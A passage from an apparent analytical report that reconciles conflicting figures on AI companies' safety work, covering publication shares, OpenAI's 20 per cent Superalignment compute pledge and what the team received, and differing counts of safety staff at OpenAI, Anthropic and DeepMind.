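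Some safety work also stays private. Delaney and colleagues point out that research on defending models against attack can help attackers, and that labs have a reason to hide safety methods from competitors when those methods also make a model more capable. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a Financial Times report in which former researchers said that DeepMind held back work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models or poor performance by Google's own. Safety researchers spend much of their time looking for weaknesses in models, so this practice could keep their papers private too.

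These restrictions lower the safety share, which partly offsets the effect of withholding capabilities research. Together they probably still raise the share, because companies have a commercial reason to hide most capabilities research but only some safety research. No outsider has measured the net effect.

### Missing posts and extra science papers

Finke's study has two more errors, both of which lower the safety share. Readers pointed them out when he posted it on LessWrong.

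The first was an omission, which a reader of Finke's post noticed. Anthropic publishes many safety articles only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. The reader supplied 15 examples, compiled by Anthropic's model Claude, and said there were many others. If half of Anthropic's 86 posts were about safety, adding these 15 would raise the share to 57 per cent. Finke replied that he would probably have to make a second version, and published Gemini's classifications so that others could check them.

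The omission may also have distorted Finke's most surprising result, a steady fall in the safety share of Anthropic's posts. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to the separate blog over time, the share on the main blog would fall even if the company's safety output were growing.

The other error concerns DeepMind, which does much more scientific work unrelated to Gemini than the other two companies. A second reader argued that companies publish such science freely while keeping most of their work on language models private. DeepMind's index therefore contains many papers that are neither safety research nor part of the race to build better chatbots, which enlarge the denominator of its figure. Finke had already warned against a direct comparison because a paper in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. He thought DeepMind's figure was closer than the other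 two to the true share of researchers' time spent on safety.

The second reader's more basic objection was that the important figure is the share of work on the most advanced language models that goes to safety, and companies publish little of their work on those models. Finke asked whether removing papers on other subjects would solve the problem, or whether only private data could. He said he would have expected companies to publish their successful results eventually, perhaps after six months. The reader answered that private data was needed, because companies rarely share research that improves their best models.

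The reports about DeepMind partly support both of them. Finke expected a six-month delay, and a study that covers several years would lose little from it. But the papers that DeepMind blocked would never appear in any count.

Strauss and colleagues avoid much of the problem with science papers by searching for terms related to generative AI. But a keyword search misses papers that use other words, as Delaney and colleagues' critics found. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, commented under Stein-Perlman's post that the study had missed about half of his team's output. He listed three papers and two blog posts, plus two more papers that would qualify under a broad definition, which he thought was fair because the study had defined work on human feedback very broadly.

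Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link on the company's website. Adding them by hand would have been unfair to the other companies, whose missing papers nobody had listed. For blog posts, he had accepted each company's own view of what counted as a paper. Anthropic's website described its short "Circuit Updates" as papers, so the study counted them but not similar posts by DeepMind's team.

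Delaney's rule is consistent, and it spared him from judging each case. It also lets a company raise its count by calling a blog post a paper. The claim record should therefore say that DeepMind's count is probably too low compared with Anthropic's, at least in interpretability.

### Trends and budgets

A publication share is most useful for following one company over time. If Lab B's safety researchers always publish more than their colleagues, the share of papers will be too high every year. But a rise from 17 to 25 per cent would still suggest that the company's research had shifted towards safety.

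The comparison works only if the company's publishing policy stays the same. Suppose Lab B starts keeping half of its non-safety papers private. It now publishes 20 safety papers and 50 others, so the safety share rises from 17 to 29 per cent even though no one has changed jobs. The analyst should therefore plot the number of safety papers and the number of other papers separately. If the share rises only because the number of other papers has fallen, the most likely explanation is a change in what the company publishes.

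DeepMind may be a real example. Finke found a slight rise in its safety share from 2023, but Strauss and colleagues found that its output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. A smaller denominator could have produced at least part of the rise. Finke also says that safety researchers he knew at DeepMind were finding it harder to get resources or permission to publish, which does not suggest that the company was moving towards safety.

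The decline in Anthropic's share of posts about safety is open to a similar doubt. Finke suggested that its safety research might have held steady while the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, had more to announce. He still concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from the period around 2023. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, given the missing blog and the small number of posts. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year. If half of them are about safety, a single year's share has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, at 90 per cent confidence. Finke's curve reduces this margin by drawing on neighbouring years, but it cannot correct for the posts missing from his data.

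Stein-Perlman calls counting papers the best available way to compare the value of companies' safety publications, but a crude one because it ignores the papers' quality. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the same post that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy". Finke suggested weighting each paper by its number of authors, which would make the count a somewhat better measure of staff effort.

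Weighting of this kind cannot convert a share of papers into a share of a budget. The analyst would also need to know how a company's spending per safety paper compares with its spending per other paper. If the two amounts were equal, a company with 17 per cent of its papers on safety would spend 17 per cent of its budget on safety. If safety cost a fifth as much per paper, the share would be about 4 per cent, and if it cost a twentieth as much, about 1 per cent. The lower figures are more plausible because training a large model can be very expensive and produce no paper, but the publication data cannot show which figure is right.

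## Putting figures on the same definition, total and date

Two claim records with different denominators or dates become comparable once the analyst converts one figure to the terms of the other. For shares, the conversion takes one line of arithmetic, because the amount behind a share stays the same whichever total the analyst divides it by:

new share = old share × old total ÷ new total

For example, Anthropic's figure of about 6 per cent of research and development compute becomes about 3.6 per cent of all compute if we assume that research and development takes 60 per cent of the total. The same formula converts a share from an earlier year to a later one, using the earlier year's total as the old total, provided that the amount being measured has not changed.

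Differences of scope are harder to reconcile. An analyst can't convert one team's compute into a whole company's safety compute without knowing how much the rest of the company used for safety. When that is unknown, the narrower figure is only a minimum for the wider one.

People who disagree about whether OpenAI kept its pledge of 20 per cent of its compute often have different ideas of who was meant to receive the compute, what total the 20 per cent was a share of, and what period the pledge covered.

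### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it. Their goal was to solve "superintelligence alignment" within four years, which meant finding ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent.

OpenAI states its compute pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in different words. In the opening paragraph, just after mentioning the new team, it dedicates 20 per cent of its compute "to this effort". Further down, it pledges 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date", over four years, to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and says it expects many teams to contribute.

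That month, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use or had placed purchase orders for. The pledge therefore did not cover compute that OpenAI had yet to order. Leike said the company wanted a share large enough to show that it was serious, but a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could spare the compute and still train leading models. When Filan asked whether the proportion would hold as more compute arrived, Leike said it depended on how things went, and that the team might need much less or might have to ask for more.

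Later versions often left out that limit. Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). When Wiblin introduced his interview with Leike on the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer, he said OpenAI would be giving "over 20%" of its computational resources. In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research.

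OpenAI's reply to the senators again limited the pledge to compute the company had secured, but changed the recipient. It said OpenAI had committed at least 20 per cent of that compute, over several years, and had always meant it for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* quotes a post from about that time in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said much the same but omitted the limit. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns* also omitted it, reporting the pledge as 20 per cent of the company's computing resources.

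| Date | Source | Recipient | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI, opening paragraph | "This effort" | Compute secured to date | Not given |
| July 2023 | OpenAI, later paragraph | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured to date | Four years |
| August 2023 | Wiblin | The Superalignment project | OpenAI's compute | Not given |
| July 2024 | US Senate | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's compute | Not given |
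| Mid-2024 | OpenAI's reply to the senators | Safety work across the company | Compute secured by July 2023 | Several years |
| Mid-2024 | Altman, quoted by Engadget | Safety work across the company | "The computing resources" | Not given |
| May 2026 | OpenAI page captured by ConductAtlas | Superintelligence alignment | "Our compute" | Not given |

The last row comes from *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policies. The service captured an OpenAI page on safety standards on 12 May 2026 that still described the Superalignment team as active, two years after OpenAI had disbanded it. The wording is probably left over from 2023 and should not count as a new promise. ConductAtlas noted that the page did not specify how OpenAI measured the compute, what period the commitment covered, or how anyone could verify it.

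### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. A few days later, in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Because they were using the 2023 total, later growth in OpenAI's compute cannot explain the shortfall.

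Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. According to them, senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, and Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Five of them said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman then returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

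The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew compares this with the pledged fifth of OpenAI's computing power, so both figures are presumably shares of the same total. But Tech Brew's summary doesn't date that total, which could be the compute secured by July 2023 or whatever OpenAI had while the team was working. It could also be research compute alone.

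The age of the hardware matters because a team's share of a company's chips can differ from its share of the computing power. Suppose a company, Lab C, has 500 old chips and 500 new ones, and each new chip does the work of three old ones. The company has the computing power of 2,000 old chips, so a team with 20 old chips has 2 per cent of the chips but only 1 per cent of the computing power. If the New Yorker's sources were counting chips, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power was lower than 1 to 2 per cent.

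### Team, problem or company

Fortune and the New Yorker both measured how much compute the team got, but the compute may not have been meant only for that team. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that it was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He said his team might develop a method, and another team good at running things at large scale might then use much of the compute on it.

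The evidence therefore best supports the reading that the compute was meant for the research problem rather than for Leike's team specifically. OpenAI named the problem as the recipient in the later paragraph of its announcement, and Leike confirmed this before there was any dispute. He also had no obvious reason to give up his own team's claim to the compute.

OpenAI's 2024 version, which counts all of its safety work, fits the announcement poorly. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making ChatGPT safer and on problems such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Leike made a similar distinction when he told Filan that other teams had taken over the alignment of current models, which had become "a really large project" after ChatGPT's success. OpenAI would have done much of that work anyway to improve its product. If that work counted towards the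 pledge, OpenAI could have met some or all of the 20 per cent without committing any extra resources.

The compute that the team used is a minimum for the compute OpenAI used on superintelligence alignment, which is in turn a minimum for all the company's safety compute. Kahn's sources could therefore be entirely right about the team even if other OpenAI staff used large amounts of compute on the same problem.

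Other teams do not seem to have taken up the unused part of the pledge. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out an approach that Kahn describes as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful ones safe.

### A fixed amount in a growing total

The timing is just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

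All three schedules are possible because "compute" can mean either capacity, which is the chips a company can run at a given moment, or an amount of use. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for four years, researchers would have had 80 per cent of what all those chips could produce in one year. If the pledge was for a fifth of one year's output, they would have had a quarter as much, whether OpenAI spread it evenly or left most of it to the end.

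As total compute grows, either amount becomes a smaller share of it. If OpenAI's capacity starts at 100 units in 2023 and triples every year, it reaches 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next three years. A permanent reserve of 20 units would then fall from 20 per cent of the total to 6.7, 2.2 and 0.7 per cent. A fifth of one year's output, spread evenly over the four years, is 5 units a year, and its share would fall from 5 per cent to 1.7, 0.6 and 0.2 per cent.

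Even if OpenAI left most of the compute to the final year, researchers would still get only a small share of its total that year. If they got 1 unit in each of the first three years, they would be owed 17 in the fourth, which would be 0.6 per cent of OpenAI's compute by then.

OpenAI's actual growth has been close to this assumption. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published capacity figures in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives them as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. These figures measure the electrical power of the data centres OpenAI uses, but newer chips do more work for the same power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. It estimates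 about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By that measure, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year.

The table below uses both measures. Each year of the pledge runs from July to July, so the end of a calendar year falls near its middle. The 2026 figures rely on outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts that Epoch AI cites, and on Epoch AI's expectation that computing power will quadruple again.

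| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 5–6 |
| 20% of 2023 capacity every year, as a share of current power | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.7–0.8% |
| The same, as a share of current computing power in H100s | 20% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 5% of 2023 capacity every year, as a share of current power | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
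| The same, as a share of current computing power in H100s | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity throughout the four years, the pledge would take about 2 per cent of the company's total compute over that period, measured by power. A fifth of one year's output would take about 0.5 per cent. The senators' wording, read as a share of whatever compute OpenAI has at the time, would require 20 per cent. The most demanding version of the pledge therefore requires about 40 times as much compute as the least demanding.

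Altman's post shows how leaving out the date can mislead readers. Twenty per cent of OpenAI's capacity was 0.04 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.38 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is nearly twice the company's entire capacity two years earlier. A reader who took the post literally would have expected more than nine times as much safety compute in 2025 as the original pledge required.

The starting capacity of 0.2 gigawatts is a rounded figure. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, and that alone means the 2.1 per cent for 2025 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.6 per cent. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's figures presumably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including those chips might raise the total by around 25 per cent. An analyst who included them in 2025 but not in 2023 would make the pledge look smaller than it was.

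The purchase orders are a bigger uncertainty, because Leike counted chips that had not yet arrived. If OpenAI's orders in July 2023 covered everything it installed up to the end of 2024, it had "secured" 0.6 gigawatts, and 20 per cent of that would be 0.12 gigawatts. That would have been 6.3 per cent of its capacity at the end of 2025, instead of 2.1 per cent. OpenAI has not published the size of its orders, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

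Some would object to measuring the pledge as a share of current compute. In the 2023 interview, Wiblin relayed a listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. He added that some people had pointed out that a pledge tied to 2023 might end up small compared with the company's future compute. Leike answered that the right comparison was with other investments in alignment. By that standard, he said, the pledge was "a lot more" than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had been spending.

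Leike's standard makes sense for experiments that need the same amount of compute each year, since a given number of chips can run as many of them in 2026 as in 2023. But some of the work he planned would grow with the models. For example, he wanted to run automated interpretability methods over a whole network, including the company's biggest model. As that model grows, a fixed amount of compute allows fewer such runs. An analyst can report both the amount and the share, since they measure different things.

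### Converting the 1 to 2 per cent

The Superalignment team lasted only ten months, so the very small percentages for 2025 and 2026 are irrelevant to how OpenAI treated it. If compute triples in a year, it grows about 2.5 times in ten months, so a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity would have been 8 per cent of its capacity in May 2024. Including compute that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received would raise that figure. If OpenAI had given the team a fifth of each delivery as it arrived, the team's share would have stayed at 20 per cent until the orders had all been delivered.

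The New Yorker's 1 to 2 per cent is far below either figure. The analyst can compare it with Fortune's account by converting it into a share of the July 2023 total, but has to do this twice because the date of the New Yorker's total is unknown.

- If the total is the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, the figure needs no conversion and stays at 1 to 2 per cent.
- If the total is the compute OpenAI had in May 2024, the figure becomes 2.5 to 5 per cent of July 2023 capacity.

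If the New Yorker's sources were right, the team therefore got between 1 and 5 per cent of July 2023 capacity. The upper end is probably too high. Counting the purchase orders would increase the 2023 total and reduce the share. The share would also be smaller if the sources were counting old chips or dividing by research compute alone.

This range is consistent with what Kahn's sources told Fortune, that the team got nothing close to 20 per cent. The New Yorker's figure adds a rough estimate of how much the team did get. Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, so the two reports may not be independent.

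The converted figure can also be compared with what the team was owed under each schedule for the pledge. If OpenAI owed it 20 per cent every year, the team got at most a quarter of its due. At 5 per cent a year, the team would have been due about 3 per cent of all the compute OpenAI could use during those ten months. If the 1 to 2 per cent is a share of that compute, the team got between a third and two thirds of what it was owed.

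A schedule that left most of the compute to the fourth year would remove the shortfall. One of Kahn's sources gave 1 or 2 per cent a year as an example of how such a schedule might begin. But the source was illustrating how vague the pledge was, and neither the announcement nor Leike's interviews mention a plan to wait. Such a plan also doesn't explain the refusals well, because a company that intended to spend most of the compute later could have told the team so.

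### What remains in dispute

Several apparent contradictions disappear once the figures use the same total and date. Leike could call the pledge a huge amount of compute and sceptics could call it a small part of OpenAI's future compute, and both could be right. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity would have been about 2 per cent of its total by the end of 2025, so spending 2 per cent of its compute on superintelligence alignment at that point would not show that OpenAI had broken its pledge.

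OpenAI's claim to be upholding the pledge and the testimony in Fortune can also both be true. If all safety work counts, the company may have met its target through teams that Kahn's sources were not describing. If only superintelligence alignment counts, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the compute it promised. At the capacity forecast for the end of 2026, its whole fleet could deliver a fifth of one year's output from its 2023 capacity in two or three days. OpenAI could therefore meet that version of the pledge at the last moment, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

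OpenAI has given two accounts of what its pledged compute was for, and they conflict whichever total or date is used. In 2023 it promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and described its other safety work as additional. In 2024 it said it had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company. The earlier account deserves more weight because OpenAI had nothing to defend at the time.

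OpenAI's refusal of the team's requests for compute would also be open to fair criticism under every reading of the pledge, even if the company later met the letter of it. In 2023 Leike told Filan he was "pretty optimistic" that his team could get more than its 20 per cent if it needed more and had a good way to spend it. By Kahn's account, OpenAI's leaders turned the team down while it was still far below 20 per cent, and the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

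Apart from Leike's public posts, the accounts of these refusals are anonymous, and some of the sources may have resented how OpenAI treated the team. But Kahn reports that some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company for talking, so they are less likely to have invented the refusals, though they may have exaggerated them. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the team's compute budget and the company's total for each quarter.

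## Reconciling counts of safety staff

Counts of safety staff also differ because of scope and date, and the widest gap is again at OpenAI. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical safety FTEs at the company in September 2025. Six months later, in its notice of Olson's column, Mentat put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, roughly thirteen times as many. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, said in August 2024 that only about 16 people working on the safety of future systems remained.

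### How McAleese counted

McAleese based his guesses on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For the big AI companies, he also read research agendas and estimated how many people worked on them. He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

His technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. A separate list of policy and governance staff adds 10 each for OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic has no entry on the governance list, so its 40 covers only technical staff, while the combined figures of 25 for OpenAI and 40 for DeepMind cover both groups. xAI is on neither list.

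This method is more likely to find people who publish than people who don't. An engineer who maintains ChatGPT's filters may work on safety full time without appearing on a paper or in a research agenda.

The survey is also a poor guide to how a company's team has changed. McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so his data list 15 safety staff at OpenAI in every year from 2016. The data therefore could not show a fall like the one Kokotajlo described.

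The post contains three different totals for technical staff. The rows of the table add up to 629. The total of 604 leaves out 25 FTEs at three organisations that the table marks as closed in 2024. One of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is still active but has moved from technical research to advocacy, and McAleese counts 5 FTEs there in the governance list. The right total to quote for technical staff in 2025 is therefore 604. The 645 printed under the table is left over from an earlier version, before McAleese corrected a duplicate entry. The governance totals also differ, with 500 FTEs in the text and 489 in the table. The technical entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are the same in both versions, so these discrepancies don't affect them.

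### Whether the survey is too low

Several readers thought McAleese's counts were too low. One was surprised at the small numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind, and McAleese replied that he could be underestimating companies that had grown quickly. Another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40people, compared with McAleese's count of 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that McAleese had listed at 10, put its technical staff at about 18.

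The governance list, by contrast, may include too many people. McAleese listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them were relevant.

One commenter noted that McAleese's 2025 data implied more than 100 technical safety researchers in 2016, while his 2022 data had implied fewer than 50 for the same year. The commenter suggested that McAleese may keep finding people who have already been in the field for years. If his latest count is as incomplete as the old one was, the commenter argued, the true number today would be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his count.

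McAleese answered that he had added organisations and changed an assumption. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. The 2025 version keeps each organisation's size constant, so it lists DeepMind as having 30 safety staff as far back as 2010. He had already agreed with another reader that this made the total for 2015 too high.

The new assumption alone can explain the jump for 2016. The organisations on the 2025 list that existed in 2016 had 108 FTEs that year if each has always been its current size. If each grew steadily from one FTE, they had about 34, which is also below 50. The revision therefore doesn't show that McAleese overlooked half the field.

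The figures for 2022 are a better test because McAleese counted that year directly. Organisations on the 2025 list that were active in 2022 have 386 FTEs at the sizes listed there, 29 per cent more than the 300 he counted at the time. Some of that difference must be growth since 2022, so the revision was less than 29 per cent.

The revisions, however, include only the people McAleese later found, and most of them come from organisations he had missed. OpenAI was on his list from the start, so any undercount there must come from missing staff. The readers' corrections for DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI are better evidence of how many staff he missed at listed organisations. They suggest that the true figure for such an organisation could be anywhere from a third higher to nearly double, which is close to the commenter's range, though for a different reason. Readers are more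 likely to write in about a bad estimate than a good one, so this range may overstate the undercount across the whole survey.

### Where the figure of 200 comes from

Much less is known about how Olson reached her total of about 373. Mentat describes these as people working full-time on safety and says the counting method is undisclosed. It includes OpenAI's 200 in the total, but it is unclear whether Olson counted those 200 herself or took the number from someone else.

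A better source for the 200 is Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee and sits on the board of its non-profit foundation. He testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage.

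Kolter also described the teams, which makes it possible to place his figure on the ladder of scopes:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
- The preparedness team deals with the company's framework for preparing for severe risks.
- The alignment team helps train models in line with human values.
- The model policy team writes the specification of how models should behave.
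- Other teams carry out investigations.

Guardrails, evaluations and alignment training belong to the middle scope. Investigations probably belong to the wide scope, if they involve finding and banning abusive users. The wide scope would also include the people who protect OpenAI's systems from intruders or deal with regulators, but the list omits them. Kolter's 200 is therefore probably a little too high for the middle scope and too low for the wide one.

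Kolter testified under oath and had access to the company's own information, so his figure is closer to a company disclosure than any outsider's count could be. He also had a reason to favor a large number, since OpenAI was defending itself against the charge of neglecting its mission. His figure agrees with the one in Mentat's notice, but OpenAI may have supplied both.

### Kokotajlo's thirty and sixteen

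Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 of them remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. Since no such system existed at the time, both numbers belong to the narrow scope.

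The number of people who left is easier to check than the number who stayed. Kokotajlo's figures imply about 14 departures. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, and Kokotajlo is the eleventh. The OpenAI spokesperson Goldman quotes defended the company's safety record but didn't give another figure.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he spoke to Fortune, so he was presumably relying on friends who still worked there. His figure of 16 counts only the people who remained from the original group. It leaves out anyone OpenAI had hired since, so the whole team may have been larger.

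Kokotajlo described a group of 16 and Kolter a staff of 200, but these figures don't necessarily conflict. Goldman notes that OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its current models, and Kokotajlo did not count them. The two men were also speaking 21 months apart.

Kokotajlo's 16 is much closer to McAleese's 15, although McAleese's counting rule fits the middle scope. If 15 were OpenAI's full middle-scope count, a group as large as Kokotajlo's would leave almost nobody to build guardrails or test models, but Kolter described whole teams doing that work. McAleese's figure for OpenAI is therefore better treated as a count of the company's visible safety researchers, somewhere between the narrow and middle scopes.

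### Splitting the thirteenfold gap

The table below adjusts McAleese's 15 step by step until it reaches 200. The causes multiply, so each row applies a factor to the result of the row above.

| Adjustment | Cause | Factor | OpenAI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical count | | | 15 |
| Add his 10 governance staff | Scope | 1.7 | 25 |
| Add six months of growth | Date | 1.1 | About 28 |
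| Add people missing from the teams he counted | Error | 1.3–2 | 37–55 |
| Add everyone else in the 200 | Mostly scope | 3.6–5.5 | 200 |

The difference in dates explains very little of the gap. McAleese estimated that the number of technical safety staff in the field was growing by 21 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent in six months. OpenAI may have grown faster. Intelligibberish reported in March 2026 that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. If its safety teams had been growing at that pace since September 2025, the difference in dates would account for a factor of about 1.5, far short of 13.

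Error accounts for a factor of 1.3 to 2, based on the readers' corrections. The two rows for scope together account for a factor of about 6 to 9, so scope is probably the main reason for the gap.

The last row is the weakest part of the calculation because it is just the remainder. It assumes about 145 to 165 people whom McAleese's method would have missed even if he had counted every visible research team correctly. The teams for safety systems, preparedness, model policy and investigations could plausibly employ that many in a company of 4,500. But Kolter gave no team sizes, so some of the remainder could come from further errors by McAleese or a generous count by OpenAI.

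Some of the gap could also come from the units, since McAleese counted FTEs while Kolter spoke of people. If 100 of Kolter's 200 people spent only half their time on safety, the 200 would amount to 150 FTEs, and the gap with McAleese's count would fall from thirteenfold to tenfold.

### Checking the result against Anthropic and DeepMind

Olson's count of safety staff is eight times McAleese's for OpenAI but only about twice his for Anthropic and DeepMind combined, when his counts include governance staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. Subtracting about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI from her total of 373 leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind, where McAleese counts 80. If Olson used one definition throughout, a difference in scope should produce similar gaps across the companies, so these figures suggest that scope doesn't explain most of the gap at OpenAI.

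Growth and undercounting could explain the whole difference between the counts of 80 and 170 at Anthropic and DeepMind. Adjusting for them raised OpenAI's count from 25 to between 37 and 55. The same proportional adjustment would raise the count of 80 to between 117 and 176, a range that includes 170.

The 373 therefore seems to count staff more broadly at OpenAI than at the other two. That could easily happen if OpenAI's figure came from the company and the others came from public profiles. It is also possible that McAleese's method works unusually badly for OpenAI, where he estimated fewer than half as many technical safety staff as at Anthropic.

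If the definitions do differ, the 3.4 per cent for the four companies combines a broad count for OpenAI with narrower counts for the others. Counting OpenAI in the same way as the others, at 37 to 55 people, would reduce the total to 210 to 228, or about 2 per cent of 11,000 employees. Counting the others as broadly as OpenAI would raise the share above 3.4 per cent by an unknown amount.

The figure of 170 is much rougher than the two estimates it was calculated from, because it is the difference between them. If the 373 were off by a fifth, the error would be about 75 people. If OpenAI's 200 were correct, that whole error would fall on Anthropic and DeepMind, and their combined safety staff could be anywhere from 95 to 245.

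### What testimony about disbanded teams adds

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk on 7 May 2026. Her team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, so its work mostly fell within the narrow scope. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and the Superalignment team. The company offered members of both teams the chance to find other jobs there, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She said about half her team also left rather than take another job at OpenAI.

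Campbell's testimony is good evidence of the direction of change, because she was at OpenAI, she was under oath, and nobody disputes that OpenAI dissolved both teams. Her testimony is less reliable on dates, at least as reporters relayed it. OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, months before the conversation she described. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* places the two closures only in "the same time period".

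The closures do not show how many safety staff OpenAI lost. If a company dissolves a 20-person safety team and ten people leave, six transfer to other safety teams and four move to products, it has lost 14 safety staff. A report that it had "disbanded its 20-person safety team" would suggest a loss of 20. The same report would be just as accurate if all 20 had moved to other safety teams and the company had lost no safety staff.

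Some of OpenAI's reassigned staff seem to have continued their work. Kolter told the court that other teams were doing part of the research that the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams had done. Kokotajlo had told Goldman that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Kolter oversees safety at OpenAI and Kokotajlo is among its best-known critics, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. Neither said how many people were involved.

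Even for a small team, it can be hard to decide who still counts. When OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team, it reassigned all the members, Intelligibberish reports. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". At the trial, he said he now thinks about the side effects of AI, such as its effects on society, the economy and national security, according to Lopatto and Field. An analyst using the wide scope could reasonably include him, while one using the narrow scope probably would not. His new title does not show what happened to the other six.

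Campbell gave no total, so OpenAI's lawyers had none to challenge in cross-examination. They instead asked her whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had enough safety staff either. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late.

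### Staff shares and company size

The share of staff who work on safety is also uncertain because estimates of total staff differ. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026) gave that figure in February, while Intelligibberish put the total at about 1,500 in March. McAleese's count of 40 would be 2 per cent of the larger workforce and 2.7 per cent of the smaller, before any correction for his undercount.

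At OpenAI the choice of date matters more. Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff would be 4.4 per cent of 4,500 employees but only 2.5 per cent of the 8,000 planned for the end of 2026. OpenAI would need to add about 155 safety staff by then to keep the proportion the same.

Safety's share of staff may also be falling across the field. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that capabilities staff were growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. With safety staff growing by 21 per cent, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would fall by 7 to 14 per cent a year.

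### Ranges for spring 2026

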